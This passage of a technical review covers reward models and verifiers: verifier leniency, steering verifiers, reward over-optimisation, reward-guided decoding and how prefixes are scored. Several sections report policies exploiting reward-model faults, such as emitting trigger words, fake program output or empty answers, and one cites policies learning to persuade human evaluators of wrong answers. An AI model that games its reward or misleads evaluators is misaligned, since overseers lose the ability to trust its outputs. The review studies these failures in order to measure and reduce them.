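| Original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Added data, steps still labelled separately | 67.0% | 6.0% |
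| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

Balanced accuracy rose from about 63% to 70%, so PRISM did more than make the model stricter. The researchers accept the extra false alarms because, in search, rejecting a correct step mostly wastes time, while accepting a wrong one can lead the policy down a wrong path. They also used both versions of the model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. The policy's accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 42.5% with PRISM and 31.2% with the original model. On Olympiad problems, its accuracy was about one percentage point lower with PRISM.

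The model in the middle row of the table stayed nearly as lenient after training on the added data, which contained one wrong step for every correct one if they had the same form as PRISM's pairs. Imbalance may have caused the bias, but further training on balanced data apparently did little to undo it. PRMBench consists of correct solutions into which a language model inserted errors, so the results don't show how well PRISM catches the coherent mistakes of a strong policy.

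### A tendency to accept before the check is written

Imbalanced step labels can't directly explain why general language models such as GPT-4.1 are lenient, because they weren't trained specifically as process reward models. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of verifier and found that when Qwen3-8B missed an error, its written check often just repeated the faulty step. In one case, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59, and the verifier accepted it without recalculating.

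They suspected that the verifier already leans towards accepting or rejecting a step before it writes the paragraph about that step. To test this, they had it check flawed solutions 16 times each and kept those whose error it sometimes caught and sometimes missed. They recorded its internal values at the blank line just before the paragraph on the wrong step and calculated a direction

d = average values before a catch − average values before a miss

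Adding a multiple of the direction d at each blank line made the verifier stricter. On the competition mathematics part of ProcessBench, the best setting cut by a third the number of flawed solutions that the verifier passed as fully correct. In the bandage example, the verifier now worked out x + 59 and rejected the step. A second direction, calculated from correct solutions, made the verifier more lenient and reduced its false alarms by 56.5%.

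Changing the internal values changed the verdicts, which is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it doesn't prove that the verdict is fixed in advance. The stricter verifier also did calculations it had previously skipped, so the direction may control how carefully it checks.

Applying the stricter direction everywhere caught more errors but rejected many more correct solutions. The full method, VerifySteer, therefore first uses a small probe to estimate from the verifier's internal values whether the solution is correct. VerifySteer then pushes the verifier towards strictness if the solution looks wrong, towards leniency if it looks right, and makes no change if the estimate falls in between. It also skips blank lines where the internal values already point in the chosen direction.

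| Verifier and test | Balanced F1 | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ProcessBench | 69.9 → 72.3 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B with long reasoning, Hard2Verify | 29.1 → 33.4 | 18.0% → 21.5% | 21.4% → 23.8% |
| FARE-20B, Hard2Verify | 41.5 → 51.1 | 28.5% → 37.3% | 23.8% → 19.0% |

An error counts as caught here only if the verifier identifies the first wrong step. FARE-20B, a version of gpt-oss-20B already trained as a verifier, gained the most from steering, so steering can help even after such training. For Qwen3-8B on *Hard2Verify*, steering also beat a majority vote over eight checks, which scored 31.2 and needed about seven times as much computation.

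Even so, the steered Qwen3-8B failed to locate nearly four in five of the first errors in solutions by the leading models of 2025, and FARE-20B failed on more than three in five. VerifySteer uses a probe to decide which solutions look wrong, so a coherent mistake that misleads the probe may make the verifier more lenient. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues didn't break down their results by policy strength, so it is unknown whether steering narrows the gap between how often verifiers catch weak and strong policies' errors.

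## What happens to the reward model's errors when a policy is trained against it?

Reinforcement learning makes a policy produce more of the answers that the reward model scores highly, including wrong answers that it overrates. Because this changes which errors the policy makes, the share of errors the reward model catches on a fixed test set before training tends to overstate the share it will catch later. In some experiments the policy's accuracy fell almost to zero, while in one it rose about as much as it did when an answer key replaced the reward model.

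### Why catch rates fall during training

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 600 right and 400 wrong. A verifier accepts all the right answers, rejects 360 of the wrong ones and accepts the other 40, so it catches 90% of the errors. Training makes rejected answers rarer. If they disappeared and the accepted answers kept their proportions, about 94% of the policy's answers would be right. But the verifier would catch none of the remaining errors, because training would have removed all the ones it could catch.

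Accuracy improves in this example even though the catch rate drops to zero. Training starts to reduce accuracy when overrated wrong answers replace right ones. With a yes-or-no verifier, this can happen if some kind of wrong answer passes on every question, including questions the policy can't solve. It happens more directly with graded scores. If right answers score 2 and a certain kind of wrong answer scores 3, the policy gets the most reward by writing only the wrong kind. A test set collected before training may contain so few of these answers that they barely affect the reward model's measured accuracy.

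### The first measurements of over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect without paying for huge numbers of human judgements by using a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train other reward models and scored the policies optimised against those models. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. The same thing happened when they simply kept the highest-scoring of many samples.

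For reinforcement learning, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the curve as

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from their starting point. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and of its training set. With α = 3 and β = 1, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 7.4 and is back at its starting level by d ≈ 20. Whatever the constants, the gain has vanished by the time d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Developers can't easily predict where the peak will be, though. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 study found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data.

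Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that policies trained on an imperfect reward also learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong. The researchers compared these with policies trained on a perfect reward, given only for correct answers to questions or for programs that passed every test. With the perfect reward, correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, evaluators often chose "unsure", because the perfect reward did not encourage convincing explanations. The comparison suggests that the persuasive errors come from faults in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The models are now old, but the results also show that human approval can be a poor measure of whether training has made a policy more accurate.

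### Random errors shrink the signal

*Checking the Checkers*, which reviews 58 studies published up to September 2026, describes a verifier that pays a reward of 1 or 0 by two error rates. The first, ρ⁺, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, or one minus the catch rate. The second, ρ⁻, is the false alarm rate. Suppose the errors are random, meaning that they depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. A wrong answer then earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one earns 1 − ρ⁻. If r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a single formula covers both:

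expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)r*

GRPO subtracts the average reward of all sampled answers to the same question. The first term is the same for every answer, so it cancels out. What remains is the true difference between the answers multiplied by

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

If half the answers are right, a perfect verifier gives right answers an advantage of 0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. A verifier with a catch rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10% has a J of 0.7, so the average advantages shrink to 0.35 and −0.35. The policy still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. At J = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below 0 they favour wrong answers. J is also the rescaled balanced accuracy from earlier, but with a perfect score of 1 instead of 100. (Some versions of GRPO also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which adds a further factor.)

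Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment covered by the review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which corresponds to a J of 0.4, where the formula predicts slow learning at worst. In a code-generation experiment with J held at 0.3, missed errors did more damage than false alarms. The final score was 14.6 when most errors were missed errors, 16.0 when most were false alarms, and 20.8 with clean rewards.

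### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. Its rate then changes as the policy produces that property more or less often. Suppose a verifier accepts every answer that contains a certain word. In a group of four answers, two are right, one is wrong but contains the word, and one is wrong and lacks it. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so training reinforces the wrong answer with the word as strongly as the right ones. Once every answer contains the word, all the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing more from them.

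Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a verifier that was perfect except for one deliberate fault. When the verifier had no fault, both models went from about 20% correct to about 90%.

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on the policy's true accuracy |
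|---|---|
| Makes random errors at a moderate rate | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
| Accepts numbers close to the right answer | Rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stalls |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses almost to zero |

*Checking the Checkers* reports a final accuracy of 64.3% with the "Certainly" fault and 0.6% with the "python" fault, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. The faults are equally crude, but the two words occur in different kinds of answer. The policy trained with the "Certainly" fault opened with the word and then mostly reasoned correctly, while the one trained with the "python" fault wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Training had reinforced this whole way of answering, which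 was bad at arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues capture the difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. It is the average advantage, as scored by a perfect verifier, of answers that contain the trigger over other answers to the same questions. A negative value means that answers with the trigger tend to be worse than average. Triggers that were common before training led to collapse if their value was negative and to a plateau if it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative value faded before they could do harm.

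A lower error rate before training did not guarantee a more accurate policy. One version of the verifier accepted numbers within a fixed distance above or below the right answer. Another accepted them on only one side, so it made fewer errors at the start, but the policies trained against it ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors push a policy steadily towards overestimates or underestimates.

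Wrongly rejecting right answers was much less dangerous, even at extreme rates. One verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the right answers. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The OLMo model got past the language detector by filling its answers with repeated English words.

When every tenth training step used a perfect verifier, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required a perfect verifier in every second step. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

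### Do real verifier errors behave like this?

The faults in those experiments were artificial, and each verifier had only one. Some naturally occurring faults have had similar effects. *Checking the Checkers* describes a language-model judge that tended to accept stock opening phrases. After a policy was trained against this judge, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on competition mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

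Other natural errors do limited harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on programming tasks with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and the same ones pass every time. A second copy of the model was trained on the same tasks with about 100 other tests per task. The smaller test sets inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of the suspect programs they rewarded were verifiably wrong. Yet on new tasks the first model scored only 0.20 points below the second, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap.

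The share of rewarded programs that were wrong held steady from the first training steps through step 400, and untrained models wrote the same wrong programs. Training thus seems to have preserved the policy's existing errors without teaching it to seek out new ones. A plausible reason is that each set of tests accepted different wrong programs, so no single trick worked on every task. A reward model applies the same parameters to every question, which may make general tricks easier to find.

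Errors that the policy and the verifier share fall between these cases. One study in the review replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the policy tended to give. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower when a tenth of the references were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A reward model that has learned the same false facts as the policy would reinforce similar errors, except where every sample repeats the error and GRPO gets no signal.

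The evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. According to the review, no one has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much tests on fixed outputs understate the errors a policy can exploit.

### Process reward scores as the only reward

Process reward models have proved easy to exploit when they supply the whole reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on hard competition problems, with the scores of one of two process models as the only reward. The scores rose above 0.8 with one model and reached 1.0 with the other, but the share of problems solved never exceeded 4%. The policy trained with the first model wrote elaborate but flawed solutions. The policy trained with the second stopped making mathematical claims,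 which left no steps that could be marked wrong.

Rephrasing the first policy's solutions without changing the mathematics removed 43% of the gain in score, so style accounted for much of the gain. The problems were far too hard for such a small policy, so it rarely wrote a correct solution that training could reinforce. This probably made the outcome worse than it would have been on easier problems.

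Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, show that an ordinary test can reveal little about this risk. They trained two process reward models on the same mathematical solutions. One learned from labels that marked the first wrong step, while the other learned without labels to match a general language model's estimates of where the first error was. The two were equally good at picking the best of eight answers, with average accuracies of 60.0% and 60.1% on three benchmarks.

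The two reward models behaved very differently when used for training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the labelled model's scores, the run collapsed in fewer than 50 iterations. With the unlabelled model, training ran to the end with no sign of exploitation, and the policy reached 82.9% on MATH-500, compared with 80.1% for a policy rewarded for correct final answers. However, a general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B policy eventually exploited both reward models. Gadetsky and colleagues have not established why the unlabelled model lasted longer.

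### A frozen reward that stayed calibrated

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Its reward model is a 27-billion-parameter language model with an added output layer that gives a probability p that an answer is correct. Two further numbers, a and b, adjust this probability:

reward = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)), and σ turns the result back into a probability. The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models and then froze everything. They used the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps of 256 answers each.

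The reward's calibration error over those 25,600 answers was 0.074, even though the policy was changing and had written none of the answers used for calibration. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with random rewards gave only 72.8%, so the improvement came from the reward. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%.

It is less clear that calibration prevented over-optimisation. A second judge, built on the same language model, took its probabilities from the ordinary next-word output. Its calibration error was nearly twice as large, at 0.141. But it also undervalued the policy's answers throughout, and the policy trained on it reached 75.5%. A large judge, a small policy and a short training run may explain the lack of exploitation better than calibration does.

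The calibration also failed on harder questions. In a separate run on problems that the policy mostly got wrong, the reward model assigned an average probability of correctness of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The share of wrong answers that it judged correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout training, so the miscalibration seems to come from the difficulty of the questions and not from the policy exploiting the reward model.

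All the training runs used one random seed, one small policy and mathematics problems with checkable answers, but the reward is meant for tasks that have no answer key. The researchers' company built the judge. Among programs written by other models, those the judge scored above 0.9 before calibration were correct only 74% of the time.

### Retraining the reward model as the policy changes

Ensembles reduce over-optimisation but fail where their members share an error. Another approach is to update the reward model during training. New human comparisons of the current policy's answers are slow and expensive to collect, so *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) reuses the old comparisons instead.

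Their argument starts from the fact that a reward model can't reproduce human preferences perfectly, so training finds a compromise that fits common kinds of answer best. The comparisons come from the starting policy, and the best compromise for its answers is generally not the best one for a later policy, even with unlimited data. To correct this, Ackermann and colleagues multiply the loss for each pair of answers A and B by an importance weight:

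weight = (π_now(A) × π_now(B)) / (π_start(A) × π_start(B))

Here π is the probability of an answer under the current or the starting policy. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting policy to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts six times as much in the loss. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss produces the same reward model as training on pairs from the current policy.

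They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for people. A 1-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with ordinary PPO and 73.6% of the time with two rounds of retraining. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, supplied the judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of this gain may not come from the weights. The method also changes the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that each round penalizes distance from the previous round's policy instead. A single-seed comparison separates the two changes.

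| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the new penalty, same reward model | 67.5% |
| New penalty and one retraining | 68.6% |
| New penalty and two retrainings | 71.7% |

The new penalty alone accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The weights were also very close to 1. Raw importance weights vary so much that a few pairs can dominate the loss, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001. Even a pair that the current policy is a million times more likely to write then gets a weight of at most about 1.01. Reweighting the old comparisons also can't correct an error that appears in none of them.

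### Retraining on failures found by search

Searching for a reward model's failures can supply examples that the old data lack. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model itself to guide the search. To produce good answers with low scores, they start with a policy trained on human preferences. At each step they consider only tokens that are likely under this policy, and favour those that lower the reward. To produce bad answers with high scores, they train a second policy on reversed preferences and favour tokens that raise the reward.

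They keep an answer if the reward model ranks it incorrectly against the other answer in the original pair, then add the corrected pair to the training data and retrain. This increased one dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs. The retrained reward models generally lost less accuracy when the test answers contained padding, repetition or misspellings, but did slightly worse with unusual capitals. On unaltered answers, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs.

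The method assumes that the first policy's answers are good and the second policy's are bad. This is reasonable for the datasets used here, which mostly concern harmful content. It is much less reasonable for factual errors, because a policy trained on preferences can still state something false, and retraining would then train the reward model to score the falsehood higher.

*Checking the Checkers* tests a similar remedy during reinforcement learning. The researchers searched for short texts that a judge wrongly accepted, then retrained the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrongly accepted answers fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search found other texts that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

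## Can a reward model judge an answer that is only partly written?

Checking an answer while the policy is still writing it could catch an error before the rest of the answer builds on it. The policy could then rewrite one bad sentence instead of the whole answer. This requires scoring a prefix, the text written so far, but most reward models are trained only on complete answers.

### What training on whole answers leaves open

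The simplest kind of guidance works token by token. For each likely next token, the system adds a reward to the policy's own log-probability:

total = log π(token | prefix) + β × r(prefix + token)

It then picks the token with the highest total. The constant β sets how much the reward counts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete answers can give partial answers any score and still fit its training data.

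In their argument, an answer's score is the sum of contributions from its tokens. Comparing complete answers constrains only the totals. If a four-token answer has to score 5, its tokens could contribute 1, 1, 1 and 2, or 0, 0, 0 and 5, or 9, −4, −3 and 3. All three fit equally well, but they give the first two tokens a combined score of 2, 0 and 5 respectively. If the whole score comes from the last token, every partial answer scores 0 and guidance has no effect until the answer is almost finished.

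The proof shows what the training objective allows, and a real network may do better. A network that gives a high score to a finished answer will probably also give a high score to the same answer without its last word. Rashid and colleagues ran a small test on 40 pairs of Reddit summaries. They cut ten pairs to 25% of their length, ten to 50% and ten to 75%, left ten whole, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. Excluding ties, the reward model matched the people's choice 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the three cut groups, and 80% of the time on the whole pairs. With so few pairs, this is only weak evidence that unfinished text is harder to score.

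In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. Given only the first five tokens of each reply, reward models scored the preferred reply above the rejected one in only 57% of pairs. Given the first 50 tokens, they did so in 60%.

Two replies can begin equally well and differ only later, which may partly explain those poor results. When language models standing in for human judges compared the same prefixes, they favoured the eventual winner in fewer than 45% of pairs at five tokens and fewer than 65% at 50. The judges could call identical prefixes a tie, which may explain why the first figure is below half. The reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of prefixes at every length. They therefore seem somewhat able to assess unfinished text, even though they often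 can't tell which reply will end up better.

The average gap between two replies' scores is also smaller early on. A 13-billion-parameter reward model took 15 tokens to reach 63% of its largest average gap, while the much smaller DeBERTa model took 35. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) found, on 50 prompts, that partial scores correlated better with final scores as the prefix grew. Some of that increase is automatic, because a longer prefix shares more text with the finished answer. Stopping in the middle of a word can also lower the score of the better candidate, according to *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025).

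### Forecasting the ending

The forecast of a value model, also called a value function, sidesteps the question of how good an unfinished text is. It averages the final reward over the ways the policy might continue:

V(prefix) = Σ π(continuation | prefix) × r(prefix + continuation)

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses two openings to show how these values depend on the way the policy usually continues. From opening A, the policy writes an answer with a reward of 6 half the time and one with a reward of −6 the other half, so A's value is the average, 0. From opening B, it always writes an answer with a reward of 4. A value function therefore ranks B above A, even though the best answer starts with A.

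They consider this a flaw, because guidance is meant to improve on what the policy would do by itself. They propose scoring each prefix by its best possible continuation, which gives A a score of 6. They train the model to do this by moving each prefix's score towards the highest score among its one-token extensions. However, A is the better choice only if the system can detect and reject the continuation worth −6. If the policy finishes the answer unaided, B is safer.

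Scoring a prefix by its best continuation seems like a poor way to catch errors. A policy can follow almost any false statement with a retraction, so a prefix that contains an error may have nearly as good a best continuation as one that doesn't. Averaging over continuations reduces this problem but can hide a confident error in another way. Suppose the policy is about to state a year and picks the wrong one 97% of the time, and the finished answer earns 1 if the year is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value is 0.03 just before the year and 0 just after the wrong one. A monitor for sudden drops in value would detect a fall of only 0.03, because the value before the year already reflected the likely mistake. The same value function would score the right year at 1, so it could easily distinguish the two years if the policy proposed both.

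Another option is to train an ordinary reward model on prefixes. In their 2024 paper, Rashid and colleagues cut both answers in each pair to the same length and gave the prefixes the labels of the complete answers. With enough data, the model learns how often answers with a given opening win in the dataset. Their 2025 paper shows that such a model can score the opening of the best answer below that of a worse one. Suppose one opening leads to the best answer and to two poor ones, while another leads to a decent answer. The dataset has three comparisons, in which the best answer beats the decent one and the decent one beats each of the poor ones. The opening of the best answer wins only one comparison in three, so it scores 0.69 points lower than the other opening.

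The opening of a losing answer may not deserve the "losing" label it inherits from the full answer. Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, cut losing summaries short and had the policy complete each of them three times. A reward model scored the original winner above the new completions 62% of the time when the cut came at a quarter of the length, and 60% when it came at half. In the remaining cases, nearly two in five, the "losing" opening led to a summary that scored at least as well as the winner.

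To remove such pairs, Xie and colleagues dropped any in which a larger reward model preferred the losing prefix. Their retrained models still ranked 50-token prefixes in the same order as the complete replies only about 65% of the time. Perfect agreement is generally impossible. In the example with openings A and B, A would have to score at least as high as B because 6 is greater than 4, and no higher than B because 4 is greater than −6.

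### Cascade Reward Sampling, step by step

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, keep the ordinary reward model and choose more carefully where to cut. They start from the observation that a language model is usually sure of the next token in the middle of a phrase and less sure at the start of a new one. Their method repeats four steps until the answer is complete:

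1. The policy writes one token at a time. Before each token, the system computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. When H reaches a threshold, the segment ends just before that token. The system also cuts off very long segments, for instance at 32 tokens.
2. The reward model scores the prompt, the text kept so far and the new segment together.
3. The system keeps the segment with probability min(1, exp((r − τ) / β)), where r is the score, τ is the required score and β is 0.7 in the main experiments.
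4. If the system doesn't keep the segment, the policy writes a new one from the same point.

A segment that reaches the required score always stays. One that falls 0.5 points short stays about 49% of the time, and one that falls 2 points short stays about 6% of the time.

The entropy threshold was 3.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama policy and 2.0 for a Mistral policy of the same size. An entropy of 3.0 corresponds to probability spread evenly over about 20 tokens, and 2.0 to about seven. Li and colleagues recommend adjusting the threshold until a typical reply has five to ten segments.

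The required score rises as the reply gets longer, because longer partial replies tend to score higher. It starts halfway between the reward model's score for the prompt alone and a final target, then rises linearly to that target. For the Llama policy the target was 8.5, so if a prompt scores 2, the required score starts at 5.25.

The target score is the same for every prompt, but the arbitrary constant in Bradley-Terry scores can differ between prompts. If all answers to a prompt score high, bad segments pass easily, and if they all score low, the system repeatedly rejects good segments. Basing the starting point partly on the prompt's own score only partly corrects for this.

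The mathematics behind the method strictly requires a value function in step 2. Li and colleagues use the reward model's score instead, arguing that the two are approximately equal at the ends of phrases. This would avoid training a separate value function, but the claim that they are approximately equal is empirical and depends on how well the reward model scores the resulting prefixes.

### Does cutting at phrase boundaries work?

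Li and colleagues compared ways of scoring the prefixes of preferred and rejected replies in HH-RLHF. An ordinary reward model with entropy-based cuts came closest to its accuracy on complete replies, ahead of two more elaborate methods from earlier work. Its scores at these cuts also correlated more strongly with the final scores than scores of fixed-length segments did. The result held on a second preference dataset, UltraFeedback.

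Entropy may not be the important part. Ending each segment at a full stop instead of using entropy gave the Mistral policy's replies slightly higher ratings from GPT-4 (7.80 out of 10, compared with 7.66) and Claude 3 (8.19, compared with 8.12), but it needed about 55% more calls to the policy. Complete phrases or sentences seem to help the reward model, and entropy is one way to find them with fewer calls to the policy.

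The gain in speed is clear. The table gives costs for the Llama policy, whose replies had at most 128 tokens.

| Method | Policy calls per reply | Reward model calls per reply | Minutes per 100 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 complete replies | 2,560 | 20 | 234.7 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN, which searches over segments | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

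Cascade Reward Sampling took 68% less time than best-of-20 with Llama and 80% less with Mistral, but only 21% to 24% less than TreeBoN. It still discards most of what the policy generates. It made 833 policy calls for a reply of at most 128 tokens, so the policy generated at least six tokens for each one kept.

The measured quality of the replies depends heavily on which judge scores them. The main results include scores from the same reward model that guided the generation, which are almost guaranteed to be high. Li and colleagues also scored each policy's replies with the reward model they had used for the other policy. The table compares unguided and guided replies.

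| Judge | Llama 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model that guided the generation | 5.80 → 8.30 | 5.05 → 12.49 |
| Reward model used for the other policy | 1.58 → 3.89 | 6.05 → 6.14 |
| GPT-4 | 5.26 → 6.28 | 7.05 → 7.65 |
| Claude 3 | 6.49 → 7.14 | 7.89 → 8.05 |

Each reward model has its own scale, so the sizes of the gains in the first two rows aren't directly comparable. But Mistral's gain is 7.44 points on its own reward model and only 0.09 on the other, where guidance moved the scores of Llama's replies by 2.5 points. GPT-4 and Claude 3 rated the guided replies higher, so guidance improved them in some way, but most of Mistral's gain in reward seems specific to its own reward model.

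A weak reward model may add very little. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model guided the Llama policy, GPT-4 scored the replies 5.48 and Claude 3 scored them 6.26. The method beat token-by-token guidance with the same small model by a wide margin, but the unguided replies in the main experiment had scored 5.26 and 6.49. The guidance may therefore not have improved the replies, though this comparison is rough because the figures come from separate runs.

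Rashid and colleagues used Cascade Reward Sampling as a baseline and found another drawback, which is that its replies to the same prompt were very similar. They generated ten replies to each prompt and measured their overlap on a scale where 1 means identical. On dialogue, the overlap was 0.86, compared with 0.29 for the unguided policy. They chose the required score themselves, so other settings might give different results. But if guided replies are this similar, comparing several of them is a much weaker check for errors than comparing unguided ones.

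### Preferences are not facts

None of these tests measured whether the replies were true. HH-RLHF records which reply people found more helpful or less harmful, and a reward model can do well on it with little factual knowledge. The policy models were also small and are now old.

Li and colleagues warn that their method depends closely on the accuracy of the reward model, especially on out-of-distribution text, where guidance can favour replies that exploit the reward model's faults. They add that developers can swap in a better reward model without retraining the policy. In a test on unfamiliar prompts from UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated the Mistral policy's replies 7.30, compared with 7.66 on HH-RLHF. The test had no unguided replies for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether guidance still helped.

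Xie and colleagues came closer to measuring errors in a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They ran Cascade Reward Sampling on two small Llama policies, with an ordinary reward model and with one they retrained on prefixes.

| Policy | Unguided | Ordinary reward model | Retrained on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.0% | 53.0% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 62.5% | 65.0% |

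With the ordinary reward model, guidance made almost no difference, although the same model was useful for choosing among 16 complete solutions, which gave 63.5% and 70.5%. Guidance worked better with the retrained model, which suggests that unfinished solutions were part of the problem. But Xie and colleagues set the entropy threshold to 7.0, equivalent to probability spread evenly over about 1,100 tokens. Entropy would rarely reach that level, so their test provides little evidence about phrase boundaries chosen with the original thresholds.

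### A confident error, worked through

The calculation below uses the published rule for Cascade Reward Sampling to derive what the method would do with an error about which the policy is internally confident. No one has reported this result from an experiment.

Suppose the policy is describing a bridge and is about to give the year it opened. To keep things simple, treat the year as a single token. The policy gives the wrong year a probability of 0.97 and three other years 0.01 each, one of which is right. The entropy is

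−0.97 log 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log 0.01 ≈ 0.17

which is far below the threshold of 3.0, so the segment doesn't end there. In fact, four options can never have an entropy above 1.39, so even a policy torn evenly between four years would not trigger a cut under either of the published thresholds. Entropy decides where a check falls, and it was never meant to detect errors. The wrong year still gets checked, because the segment ends sooner or later and the reward model then scores all of it.

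Whether the error survives now depends on the reward model alone. Suppose the policy proposes the segment with the wrong year 97% of the time and one with the right year the other 3% (ignoring the other wrong years). The reward model correctly scores the right segment at the required level, so the system always keeps it. It scores the wrong segment 1 point lower, so the system keeps that one with probability exp(−1/0.7), or about 24%. On any one attempt, the chances are:

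- the policy proposes the wrong segment and the system keeps it: 0.97 × 0.24 ≈ 0.23
- the policy proposes the right segment and the system keeps it: 0.03 × 1 = 0.03
- the system rejects the segment and tries again: about 0.74

The wrong segment therefore ends up in the answer 0.23 / (0.23 + 0.03), or about 89%, of the time. The reward model ranked the two segments correctly, and the system rejected the wrong one on three attempts out of four, but the policy kept proposing it until it was accepted. With a shortfall of 3 points, the wrong segment ends up in the answer about 31% of the time, but the system needs an average of 23 attempts instead of four.

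The table shows how often the wrong segment survives for other levels of confidence.

| Shortfall | Policy proposes it 80% of the time | 97% of the time | 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1 point | 49% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 3 points | 5% | 31% | 93% |

A shortfall of 3 points is sizable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it means the reward model gives the right segment a 95% chance of being preferred, compared with 73% for a shortfall of 1 point. Two segments that differ only in a year may well score less than 3 points apart, particularly early in a reply, and the reward model may even score the wrong one higher.

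The required score also has to be set at the right level. If the correct segment scores 7 and the wrong one 6, a required score of 5 lets both through, and the error survives 97% of the time. Raising the requirement to 7 reduces this to 89%. Raising it further to 9 makes both segments less likely to pass by the same factor, so the error still survives 89% of the time, after an average of 66 attempts.

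A stricter rule would keep only segments that reach the required score. In this example, it would always end with the right year, after 33 attempts on average. When Li and colleagues tried such a rule with the Llama policy, the average reward rose from 8.71 to 9.01 and the number of policy calls from 744 to 1,090. But a strict rule depends even more on the reward model, because a correct segment that scores slightly too low can never pass.

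When an error is self-consistent, the policy never proposes the right year. The original rule then eventually accepts the wrong segment, after about four attempts on average if the shortfall is 1 point and 73 if it is 3 points. The strict rule would reject it forever. The published algorithm has no step for giving up or withholding the answer.

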